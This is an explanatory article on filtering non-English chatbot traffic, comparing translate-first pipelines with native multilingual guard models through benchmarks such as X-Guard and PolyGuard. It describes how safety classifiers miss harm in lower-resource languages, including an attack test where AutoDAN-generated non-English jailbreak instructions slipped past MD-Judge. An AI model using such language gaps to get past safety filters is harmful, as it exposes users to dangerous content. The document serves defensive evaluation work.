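# Filtering non-English AI traffic: translating into English first or classifying in the original language

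## Why filters built for English miss harm in other languages

AI chatbot services filter users' questions and the models' answers to stop harmful text such as bomb-making instructions, threats or encouragement of self-harm. Developers have trained most of these filters mainly on English, but a good share of the traffic is in other languages. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations, in 95 languages, that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. English accounted for 61.8%, Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reached 3%.

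An English filter loses accuracy on other languages, sometimes a great deal. A service has two main ways to cover those languages. It can translate each message into English and run the English filter on the translation, or it can run a filter trained on many languages directly on the original text.

### What a guard model does

The usual filter today is a guard model, a classifier that labels a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe and is separate from the chat model. Most recent guards are language models that developers have trained further on examples with safety labels. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a guard can still stop a message when that training fails.

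A guard can check prompts before they reach the chat model, the model's responses, or both. According to Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a technical report from the company Astroware AI, most production systems now check both. They argue for checking responses because a harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. A question about how toxic a pesticide is may draw a reply that, several paragraphs in, gives a recipe for making the poison. A harmful question can also be met with a refusal, which is a safe response to an unsafe prompt, so prompts and responses need separate labels.

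Guards differ in what they output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that writes a short verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe), then a harm category such as violence or self-harm, and, for responses, whether the assistant refused. The operator decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. Other guards return a number. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, and the service can cut the reply off once that probability reaches 0.975 for one token or 0.70 for two in a row. Lowering such a threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent text, so any guard's error rate depends partly on its operator's choices.

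### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages in some language other than English, and 30 of them are unsafe. The counts below are invented, but the share is realistic. Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over the user messages in their collection and it flagged 2.9%; they cite 3.08% and 6.05% for two older collections of real chats. In *ToxicChat* (2023), where human annotators labelled messages to a public chatbot demo, 7.22% were toxic. (The moderation tool is itself a classifier. If it misses harm outside English, the first three figures are too low.)

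| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Safe messages | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter catches: 12 of 30, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe messages that it wrongly flags: 10 of 970, about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe, here 12 of 22, or 55%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

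F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That gives 0.46, which papers often print as 46. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a filter needs to do well on both to get a high F1.

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 messages that the filter labels correctly, is 97.2%, even though the filter misses 18 of the 30 harmful messages. A filter that flagged nothing would score 97.0%. Google's online machine-learning course gives the same warning with a rarer class, where positives make up 1% of cases and a useless model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate. Suppose that the same filter catches 27 of 30 harmful messages in English, with the same ten false alarms. Its English accuracy is 98.7%. Recall is 90% in English and 40% in the other language, but accuracy differs by only 1.5 percentage points, which an operator watching only accuracy could easily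 dismiss as noise.

All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, does not. AUC is the share of pairs of one unsafe and one safe message in which the unsafe message gets the higher score. The 30 unsafe and 970 safe messages form 29,100 such pairs, so if the unsafe message scores higher in 26,190 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, as Google's course explains. AUC is useful for comparing guards, but it can hide the failure discussed here. A guard may give every Swahili message, safe or unsafe, a lower score than its English equivalent. It can do this without changing the ranking within Swahili, so the AUC stays the same even though fewer unsafe messages reach the threshold and recall drops.

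F1 also depends on the share of unsafe messages in the test set. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter in the table would score 0.57 on a set split evenly between safe and unsafe messages. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, but scores for two languages within one test set can be compared fairly well.

### The 2024 guardrail benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, October 2024) was the first systematic test of guard models across languages. It tested four open guards. Two were Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, of which only Llama Guard 3 had stated support for several languages. The others were Aegis-Defensive, an earlier Llama Guard further trained on the Aegis safety dataset, and MD-Judge, a classifier built on the language model Mistral 7B.

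The test suite had seven datasets. Four already existed in several languages. The other three (ToxicChat, Aegis and OpenAI's Moderation set) were only in English, so Yang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate them into eight languages. They grouped these languages by how much text each has on the web: Chinese, German and Russian as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian as medium, and Bengali and Swahili as low. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data to train on, but it may still have many speakers, as Bengali does with well over 200 million.

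The table gives F1 for spotting unsafe prompts on five of the datasets, first in English and then in the other languages.

| Guard | Moderation | Aegis | ToxicChat | RTP-LX | XSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.8 → 56.4 | 85.0 → 79.0 | 63.8 → 43.9 | 86.9 → 86.6 | 67.6 → 73.1 |
| MD-Judge | 76.8 → 67.0 | 84.6 → 35.3 | 81.1 → 47.4 | 92.1 → 43.1 | 58.6 → 28.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.9 → 73.5 | 59.8 → 55.9 | 42.1 → 33.6 | 40.3 → 35.8 | 35.8 → 32.9 |
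| Llama Guard 3 | 78.2 → 74.2 | 68.8 → 63.7 | 46.3 → 42.2 | 49.4 → 45.3 | 42.7 → 39.4 |

Scores were lower outside English in nineteen of the twenty comparisons. MD-Judge, which ranked first or second in English on every dataset, fell the most, losing about half its score on Aegis, RTP-LX and XSafety. The two Llama Guard models lost far less, but a small drop doesn't mean a filter is good. On ToxicChat, MD-Judge scored 47.4 outside English, still higher than Llama Guard 3's 46.3 in English.

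Yang and colleagues also broke down Aegis-Defensive's scores by language resource level. On ToxicChat, its F1 fell from 63.8 in English to 53.7 in the high-resource languages, 45.0 in the medium-resource languages, and 23.1 in Bengali and Swahili. Its scores fell in the same order on the other two translated sets, but less steeply.

Aegis-Defensive's XSafety score is the only one in the table that rises outside English. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a high false-positive rate on low-resource languages, meaning the guard tended to call non-English text unsafe regardless of its content. XSafety contains only unsafe prompts, so false alarms can't lower a guard's score, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100. Despite its higher score, this guard is worse for a Swahili speaker with an ordinary question, because it is more likely to flag the question as unsafe.

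MD-Judge made the opposite error and missed harmful prompts. Every prompt in the XSafety test set is unsafe, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends on recall alone. MD-Judge's F1 scores therefore imply that it caught roughly 41% of the unsafe prompts in English and 17% in the other languages. A filter built for English can fail in another language by letting harm through or by blocking harmless messages, and F1 alone does not distinguish between the two.

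It is harder to tell from this benchmark why the scores fall. The obvious explanation is training data. A guard model learns what counts as "unsafe" from labelled examples, and if those are in English, it can apply what it learned to Bengali only through the Bengali its underlying language model learned earlier. This fits the larger drops in lower-resource languages, and it fits the modest loss of three to five points for Llama Guard 3, which has stated multilingual support. But Llama Guard 2 lacks that stated support and lost only two to nine points, so the underlying model probably matters too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

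Another test, using deliberate attacks, suggests that filters miss harm in other languages partly because they rely on English wording. When Yang and colleagues placed a malicious English instruction in front of harmful prompts in other languages, MD-Judge's F1 was 99.6. When they instead generated malicious instructions in those other languages, using an automated attack method called AutoDAN, its F1 was 13.2. The two sets of instructions differ in more than language, so the drop cannot be attributed to language alone. Still, a drop of that size is what one would expect if the guard had been reacting to the English instruction.

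Some of the low scores have little to do with language, because guards and datasets define "unsafe" differently. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 2 the RTP-LX dataset's own definitions, its F1 rose from 40.3 to 53.3 in English and from 35.8 to 51.8 in other languages, which narrowed the gap between them. But the same approach made MD-Judge worse on the non-English Moderation set.

The translated test sets are a weak point too. Yang and colleagues used only Google Translate and acknowledge that it may have introduced inaccuracies. If the translator softened a threat into something mild, the benchmark would penalize a guard for correctly calling the result safe. Machine-translated test sets are common in this field, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, argue that translation often loses the local expressions and cultural meanings needed to judge safety. Mistranslation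 could account for part of the fall, probably more of it in Swahili than in German. It does not explain MD-Judge's collapse on Aegis well, because the other three guards were tested on the same translations and lost between four and six points.

Those four guards are now outdated, but the gap remains. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models on ten African languages, and seven scored lower than in English. One multilingual guard, CultureGuard, fell from 86.8 in English to 67.0 in the African languages. The gap can be small where developers train for the languages concerned. *IndicGuard* (2026), which covers English and ten Indic languages, reports an average F1 only about one point lower in the Indic languages.

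This does not necessarily apply to chat models' own refusals. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 chat model configurations with harmful prompts and found 22 whose safeguards were easier to break in English than in low-resource languages.

### Two designs, one sentence

The Spanish question "¿Cómo mato un proceso que no responde?" means "How do I kill a process that isn't responding?" It is harmless, since the person asking has a frozen program, but it is a fair test because a crude filter might flag the verb "mato" ("kill").

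In a translate-first pipeline, a translation system turns the Spanish sentence into English. An English guard then checks the translation and, if all goes well, classifies it as a routine computing question and returns "safe". The service sends the original Spanish to the chat model. If the service also filters answers, it translates and checks the Spanish reply in the same way before the user gets it. The guard never receives the Spanish, so its verdict can only be as good as the translation. For example, "proceso" can also mean a court case, and a translator that picked that sense would give the guard a question about killing a trial.

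A native multilingual guard is a guard model trained on several languages to classify the original text. It labels the Spanish sentence directly, which avoids translation errors and requires one fewer model. But its accuracy depends on how well it learned Spanish, and in particular how well it learned to recognize harm expressed in Spanish.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, calls the two routes "translate-classify" and "classify". It also draws on an older distinction that makes the contrast between them less sharp. Developers can translate each message when it arrives (translate-test) or translate the training examples beforehand (translate-train). Most native guards depend at least partly on translate-train. The Qwen Team lacked enough safety data in other languages, so it used machine translation to put its training examples into 15 more languages. For *SingGuard*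 (2026), a team at Ant Group also machine-translated Chinese and English training text into further languages, then re-checked every translated example because translation can weaken a harmful request or change its correct label.

Both designs are therefore affected by machine translation errors. One translates during training, when developers have time to find and discard bad translations, while the other translates as it runs. In the second case, a bad translation determines how the filter handles someone's message.

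## The case for translating into English first

Machine-translating text before filtering it adds another step that can fail. People who favour this design accept that risk because most of what makes a filter good already exists in English, and translation makes it usable for other languages.

The main advantage of English is labelled data. Many other languages have no collection of labelled safety examples. *Translate, then Detect*, which compares the two designs across 17 languages, is aimed at practitioners who lack such data. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that translation can compete because English toxicity detectors are comparatively mature. An operator that started with English-speaking users has also tuned its policy in English by settling borderline cases and adjusting thresholds.

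Commercial filters have language gaps too. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* distinguishes languages for which Amazon has tuned and tested a filter from those in which it has only tested one, and warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. This gives operators with users in unsupported languages a reason to translate, though it isn't evidence that Amazon or its customers do.

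Supporters also argue from maintenance. *XNLI* (2018), which introduced a widely used test of language understanding in 15 languages, set out the trade as it then stood. Translating the training data meant training and maintaining a separate classifier for each language, while translating incoming text needed only one classifier but a lot of computation at run time. Native multilingual guards have weakened this argument, since one model now covers many languages, but their training data still multiplies. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), developers first generated harmful examples and harmless near-matches in English, then translated them for a guard covering 46 languages, then merged everything into one training set. If the policy changes, they have to repeat at least part of that work. The operator of a translate-first pipeline updates the English guard once. (It should still test the new rule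 in each language, because a translator may handle the new kind of harm badly.)

The translation also helps human moderators. A team with nobody who reads Amharic can still read the English text that the guard classified and see the reason for the result.

A better translator can also improve the filter without any retraining. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023) kept an English classifier fixed and swapped the translations supplied with the XNLI test for ones from NLLB, Meta's open translation model. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.9%. The same switch in a multilingual classifier's training data raised accuracy only from 83.3% to 83.5%. On a test of cause and effect, however, switching to NLLB lowered the English classifier's accuracy from 75.9% to 72.9%, so an operator can't assume that a new translator will help.

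### Translate-test before guard models

Translating into English first is a much older method than guard models. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) used it as a baseline for classifying reviews as positive or negative, and cites sentiment studies from as early as 2004 that used machine translation.

The XNLI paper named this approach "translate test". The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Translating into English gave the best result in all 14 non-English languages. In Swahili, it scored 61.8%, compared with 58.2% for classifiers trained on translated data and 55.7% for the best multilingual encoder. A multilingual encoder is a model that represents sentences from different languages in a shared form.

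Multilingual models soon overtook translate-test. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages, which outperformed translate-test on XNLI. According to Artetxe and colleagues, researchers then largely stopped including translate-test even as a baseline.

They suspected that earlier tests had underestimated the approach, partly because the translations were weak and partly because the English classifier was trained on ordinary English but tested on translated English. To reduce that mismatch, they translated the English training examples into other languages and back, then trained on both the results and the originals. With the translator unchanged, XNLI accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2%. They also adapted the translator to the style of the training data. The table gives accuracy on their six tasks. RoBERTa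 is the English-only counterpart of XLM-R, and DeBERTa is a stronger English-only model.

| Method | XNLI | Paraphrase | Review ratings | Cause and effect | Story endings | School exams | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, English training data | 80.1 | 87.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 84.6 | 36.0 | 69.6 |
| XLM-R, translated training data | 84.3 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 86.7 | 35.2 | 70.9 |
| Translate-test, RoBERTa | 85.9 | 89.3 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 91.2 | 36.4 | 72.9 |
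| Translate-test, DeBERTa | 86.7 | 90.3 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 93.8 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

Translate-test won four of the six tasks, losing on identifying paraphrases and predicting the star rating of a review. Much of its lead comes from DeBERTa being a better model, but a supporter would count that as an advantage of translating, since it lets a service use the best English model available. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that tasks needing common sense or knowledge gain most from a stronger English model, while the noise from translation outweighs that gain in shallower tasks such as sentiment analysis.

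Safety filtering probably involves both kinds of task. Spotting an insult resembles sentiment analysis, but recognizing that a question about pesticides is really a request for a poison takes knowledge and inference. These results make translating first a serious option for filtering, but they don't show whether it works better than classifying in the original language.

Even a model that can read a language may do better in English. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) had seven language models translate test questions into English and then answer their own translations. Every model scored higher this way than on the original text, by 0.3 to 3.5 points on average over five tasks. Using a separate translator, NLLB, raised scores further, although its advantage was smaller for larger models. The models' own translations should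 not have helped if the models had simply failed to understand the other language, so they seem to have had abilities that they used less well outside English.

Those were small models by today's standards, and none had been further trained to follow instructions. More recent results still favour translation on some tasks, but less consistently. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that English translations helped most models match claims to existing fact-checks. The exception was Command R+, which was trained on more languages and did better with the original text. *Beyond English* (2025) found that translating only selected parts of a prompt consistently beat both translating all of it and translating none.

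In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%, still far below its 80% on English claims. A Qwen model started higher, at 34.2%, but rose only to 42.6%. Translating Greek claims also produced a large gain for Llama and a small one for Qwen. Translation seems to help most where the model is weak in the original language, so the case for it would weaken as multilingual models improve.

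However, *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful memes, found that translation removed context that the models needed and lowered detection. Memes rely heavily on shared cultural references, so the loss may be smaller for a plain question to a chatbot.

### From message to verdict

A translate-first pipeline has five steps: detect the language, route the message, translate it, classify the translation and apply a threshold. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a public system that follows nearly all of this design.

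X-Guard detects languages with the open-source library langdetect. It splits a message into sentences, or into groups of words if necessary, labels each piece, and then joins neighbouring pieces in the same language. A detector can mislabel very short messages, which contain few clues to their language, and can confuse closely related languages. If it labels a Spanish message as English, the message goes untranslated to a guard that may handle Spanish poorly.

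X-Guard's routing is simple because it sends English straight to the safety evaluator and everything else to a single translator. A service with several translators can send a message to the wrong one, and it also needs a rule for languages that none of them covers. Blocking all messages in those languages would shut out their speakers, but letting them all through would leave an easy way around the filter.

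Translation can do the most damage. It may lose information from the message and, according to the survey of toxicity detection, can also add toxic content that the original did not have. The survey describes trouble as especially likely with dialects, mixed languages and languages with complex word forms. If the translator is a safety-trained chat model, it may refuse to translate a harmful message, and the guard then receives the refusal instead of the message. The researchers at Meta ran into this problem in *Translate, then Detect*.

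The guard can misclassify even a faithful translation, because translated English differs from ordinary English. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to tell translated English from original English. It recognised machine translations 90% of the time, although it had not been trained on any. A guard trained only on original English therefore has to classify somewhat unfamiliar text whenever a message has been translated.

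That unfamiliarity also affects the threshold. If translations of harmful messages tend to score lower than harmful messages written in English, a threshold chosen on English data will let too many of the translated ones through. X-Guard's evaluator outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has no score threshold for an operator to adjust.

Artetxe and colleagues found a way to separate the effects of lost meaning from those of unfamiliar style. Here, acc(A, B) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on A and tested on B. "Original" is ordinary English, and "returned" is the same English translated into another language and back.

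Loss from missing information = [acc(original, original) − acc(returned, returned)] ÷ 2

Loss from unfamiliar style = [acc(returned, returned) − acc(original, returned)] ÷ 2

In the first formula, the classifier always trains on the kind of text it is tested on, so any drop must come from information lost in translation. In the second, the test text stays the same and only the training text changes. The division by two assumes that each of the two passes through translation does equal harm. Most of the loss came from missing information, and translation did more damage in low-resource languages and in languages distant from English. Training the guard on translated English can reduce the style problem, but no guard can recover a threat that translation has removed from the text.

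One remedy is to train the translator and classifier together. In *T3L* (2023), the translator produces "soft" translations, which keep probabilities over possible words instead of selecting one, so that the classifier's errors can be used to correct the translator during training. This significantly improved results over a competitive baseline on three classification datasets. However, joint training makes the design somewhat less convenient, because replacing the translator would probably mean tuning both parts again.

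### What lost meaning costs in recall

A simple model shows how translation affects recall. Let q be the share of unsafe messages whose harm survives translation, r the guard's recall on those messages, and s its recall on the rest. The pipeline's overall recall is

R = q·r + (1 − q)·s

In a guideline that Zhang and colleagues used for rating translations, "how to hotwire a car" fails to survive when it is translated as "how to start a car", which is grammatical but loses the harmful intent. The guard may still flag some such messages, perhaps because a suspicious word remains, so s is usually above zero.

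With invented but plausible values of q = 0.85, r = 0.90 and s = 0.20, 850 of 1,000 unsafe messages keep their harm in translation, and the guard catches 765 of them. It also catches 30 of the other 150, for a total of 795, so R = 0.795. At the same false-positive rate, a native guard beats this pipeline if it catches more than 79.5% of unsafe messages, even if it falls well short of the English guard's 90%.

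Each percentage point of q is worth r − s, here 0.7 points of recall. A better translator that raised q to 0.95 would lift recall to 86.5%, while q = 0.60, which might describe a poorly supported language, would give 62%. For a native guard with recall N, the translate-first pipeline wins when

q > (N − s) ÷ (r − s)

To match a classifier that works in the original language with 70% recall, the translator needs to preserve the harm in just over 71% of unsafe messages. If that classifier has 90% recall, even perfect translation only ties with it.

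The model leaves out false alarms, which translation can also cause. It treats r as a fixed property of the guard, but the messages that survive translation may be blunt ones that any filter would catch. An operator would have to measure all three numbers for each language.

### X-Guard in 132 languages

Upadhayay and Behzadan, at the University of New Haven, first posted X-Guard in April 2025. They built its translator from mBART-50, an open model that could translate 49 languages into English. They suspected that mBART-50's training data had included little harmful text, which would leave it poorly prepared for filtering. To fix this and add languages, they took about 39,000 model responses to prompts from two safety datasets and used Google Cloud Translation to translate them into 132 languages. They then fine-tuned mBART-50 to translate them back into English.

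The evaluator is a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5. It first writes a short assessment in English, then gives a label and, for unsafe text, a harm category. Its training labels came from a set of five models and moderation tools, with a text labeled unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 100,000 examples, the evaluator was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels, correct categories and the right format.

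Fine-tuning improved the translator a great deal. The table gives average scores for languages that mBART-50 already covered and for languages new to it. BLEU and chrF measure how closely a translation matches a reference, BLEU by word sequences and chrF by character sequences, and higher is better. Translation edit rate is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, per 100 reference words, so lower is better.

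| Measure | Covered: before | Covered: after | New: before | New: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 22.56 | 39.72 | 3.62 | 19.07 |
| chrF | 40.09 | 56.61 | 15.01 | 39.23 |
| Translation edit rate | 415.64 | 373.30 | 1,206.21 | 342.92 |

Fine-tuning improved the translator from almost useless to poor in the new languages, but the edit rates remain strangely high. A rate above 300 means more than three edits for every word of the reference, which suggests that some outputs were much longer than the original message.

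To test the whole system, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 English responses into the other languages, which gave about 65,000 test texts. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. Recall on unsafe text fell from 96% to 65%, and the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 23%. The rise in false positives is arguably worse for a working service. At those rates, if 30 of 1,000 ordinary messages were unsafe, the system would catch about 20 of them and wrongly flag about 223 safe messages.

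The recall formula gives a rough estimate of how much meaning the translator lost. Suppose the evaluator catches 96% of the unsafe texts whose harm survives translation, the same as its recall in English. An overall recall of 65% would then mean that the translator lost the harm in about 32% of the unsafe texts if the evaluator never flagged those texts, or about 42% if it flagged them as often as it flagged safe texts.

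Upadhayay and Behzadan compared X-Guard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, which reads text in its original language. X-Guard was much more accurate in the seven non-English languages that Llama Guard 3 officially supports.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| Hindi | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Portuguese | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| Thai | 81.0 | 75.0 |
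| French | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| Italian | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| Spanish | 70.8 | 80.6 |

X-Guard, which has 3.7 billion parameters in total, scored higher than Llama Guard in four languages and lower in three. Its lead in Portuguese was about seven texts out of 500. Across the seven languages, X-Guard averaged 77.8% and Llama Guard 79.3%. The much smaller 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored between 48% and 54%, close to chance.

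The test probably favours X-Guard. Much of X-Guard's training data came from the same kind of uncensored model as the 500 test responses and was labelled by the same jury method, while Llama Guard follows Meta's own definition of unsafe. No human annotators checked the jury's labels. All the non-English texts were also translated from English, so the test provides little evidence about slang or insults that exist only in another language.

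The losses in French, Italian and Spanish are unexpected, because these are among the easier languages to translate into English and mBART-50 covered all three from the start. With good translations, French accuracy should have come close to the 97.2% that the same evaluator reached in English, but it was 70.4%. The most likely cause is this particular translator, and a stronger one might close much of the gap, though the paper does not test that.

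Upadhayay and Behzadan reach much the same diagnosis. They traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and think that stretching one translator from 50 languages to 132 on limited data made it worse across the board. They acknowledge that the cascade adds a point of failure that a single classifier does not have, and call X-Guard more of a proof of concept than a finished product. Their proposed fix keeps the design and replaces the single translator with specialised ones for particular languages, language families or scripts. (They also tested X-Guard on prompts that mix languages, where it beat Llama Guard.)

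One of X-Guard's own examples complicates the argument that reviewers can read the translation. In a message in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, the user describes a plan to burn down local government offices and asks how to burn the building. X-Guard's translation opens with the situation in the Gaza Strip, moves on to relocating a family's district office, and ends with the statement that a building's foundations can be damaged on purpose. The evaluator correctly labelled this unsafe, but a reviewer reading only the English would not have known what the user had asked.

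### Translation as a check and as a possible fix

Developers of native guards also use the translate-first method to check their training data. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English safety examples to other cultures and translated them into other languages with Google Translate. It then translated the results back into English, ran an English guard on them and compared the safety labels before and after, so this step needed no model that understood the other languages. An operator could use a similar round trip to look for languages in which translation often changes the verdict. This would be a rough guide, since the text is translated twice and the English guard makes its own mistakes.

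Translate-first may also suit guards for AI agents, which check each action an agent is about to take, such as sending an email. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request into other languages and left the action unchanged. Many small and open guards changed their verdicts, and several mid-sized ones blocked more harmless actions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that translating requests into English before they reach the guard might reduce this overblocking, but they did not test it. The strongest guards would have little to fix. Error rates did not change significantly for Claude Sonnet 5 in the three languages tested, or for Gemini 3.8 Flash in five.

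## The case for classifying in the original language

X-Guard lost much of its accuracy when it classified machine translations. Supporters of native multilingual guards would remove the translation step because a translation model can obscure a threat or refuse to translate it.

Classifying in the original language also keeps slang and local references intact. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that when language models translated its training prompts, terse requests in internet style came back as polished sentences and slang tended to disappear. Its developers therefore made the translator name each prompt's tone before translating it. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* found that translation hurt large and small models alike, and calls translation-based pipelines "an unreliable and counterproductive strategy" for moderation worldwide, though evidence from memes is limited support for such a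 broad conclusion.

Leaving slang untranslated helps only if the guard recognises it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that multilingual guards rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data, which will contain few insults that exist only in Thai, for example. A guard may still recognise such insults because its base model was trained on ordinary Thai text, but the guard has been trained on few or no labelled examples of them.

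Classifying in the original language also saves time, because a translate-first pipeline adds the translator's time to the guard's. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) timed several guards on 1,024-token texts. The median was 309 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages, and 72 milliseconds for its half-billion-parameter version. Two small multilingual classifiers of their own took 13 and 16 milliseconds but were much less accurate. On PolyGuard's test prompts, they scored 69 and 59 in macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe text), against 91 for the large PolyGuard.

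Perhaps the most important argument is that a model can apply what it learned in one language to others, which is called transfer. A base model trained on text in many languages represents similar sentences in similar ways, so labelled examples in Spanish can improve a guard's judgement in Portuguese. If transfer works well, developers don't need safety data in every language, and English loses much of its advantage. English examples alone do not seem to be enough. In early tests for *HaloGuard 1.0*, guards missed harmful prompts far more often in translation than in English. The case for classifying in the original language therefore depends on how much it helps to add examples in a few more languages.

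### How PolyGuard learned 17 languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a native guard that they trained on 1.91 million samples and released in April 2025. It covers 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Swedish. None are low-resource languages, because the researchers lacked models good enough to produce training data for those.

They started with WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and responses already labelled safe or unsafe. To add harm categories, they had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o label every sample, then settled disagreements with the existing labels and a third model, Llama 3.1 405B. That model tended to flag more samples as unsafe, so the final labels lean that way too.

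Next they translated the collection with two open translation models, TowerInstruct for the nine languages it supports and NLLB for the rest. This gave 1.47 million samples. Each translation kept the label of its English original, so they didn't have to label the same content again in every language. However, the label was wrong if the translation had softened a threat.

Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade translations of 1,725 test items to see how often the translators made mistakes. It rated 47 of TowerInstruct's Spanish prompts and 162 of its Chinese prompts as bad. The chatbot responses were harder to translate. In Spanish, GPT-4o rated only 583 of them as entirely correct and 85 as bad, and the rest had a few errors.

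The other 0.43 million samples came from real conversations in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Only GPT-4o labelled these, because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly outside English. The most common unsafe categories were non-violent crime and hate in WildGuardMix, and sex crimes and sexual content in the real conversations.

Three annotators per item then checked 50 items in each of the 16 non-English languages. They scored the translations 81 out of 100 on average. They also labelled both the English text and its translation as harmful or safe, and the majority labels nearly always matched. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, averaged 0.94 between the two versions and was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76.

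That supports copying the labels, though 50 items per language is a small sample and the same people judged both versions. The sample also included test items, which GPT-4o had translated more carefully, by drafting, criticizing and revising. The annotators agreed far less with one another on whether a text was harmful, with an alpha of 0.46. In these languages, disagreement about what counts as harm probably adds more noise to the labels than translation does.

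Finally, Kumar and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and half a billion parameters and a Ministral model with 8 billion. They made one pass through the data using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The resulting guards predict whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, whether its response is harmful, and which harm categories apply to the request and the response.

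### PolyGuard on its own test set and elsewhere

The table gives F1 on PolyGuard's own test set of 29,000 samples and average F1 on four other test collections in English and other languages.

| Guard | Own set: harmful requests | Own set: harmful responses | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.1 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 83.8 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
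| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.5 | – | 70.5 |
| MD-Judge | 43.5 | 49.1 | 58.1 |

PolyGuard's own test set is a translation of WildGuardMix's test samples. Most of PolyGuard's training data also comes from WildGuardMix, and Kumar and colleagues describe the test set as in-distribution. On the other test collections, the 7B model's lead narrows from 19 points to 14 over Llama Guard 3 and from 21 points to 4 over Aegis-Defensive.

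The lead over Llama Guard 3 has held up in someone else's hands. The NVIDIA team behind *CultureGuard* ran both guards on eight tests in up to nine languages, and PolyGuard averaged 83.1 against 63.9. Two of those tests used PolyGuard's own set, but it also won the other six, several of them by wide margins. (In Kumar and colleagues' tests it beat the other guards on average on text that mixes languages too.)

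A high score on PolyGuard's test set is weak evidence of how well a guard will do on other text. *SingGuard* reports that many guards score 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, and one version of Qwen3Guard dropped from 84 to 52. PolyGuard did better on RTP-LX, scoring 83.2 outside English and 91.3 in English. Its worst result was on XSafety, where its F1 dropped from 72 in English to 35 in the other languages. Most guards in that comparison dropped sharply on XSafety, so its labels, supplied by GPT-4o, may be part of the reason.

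Kumar and colleagues also trained each model on the translated samples alone and on the real conversations alone. The first results column below is the average of all scores on PolyGuard's own test set, including those for refusals and harm categories. The last column is recall on eight collections of toxic or unsafe text.

| Model | Training data | Own test set | Other collections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
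| 7B | Translated | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| 7B | Real | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| 7B | Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| 8B | Translated | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| 8B | Real | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
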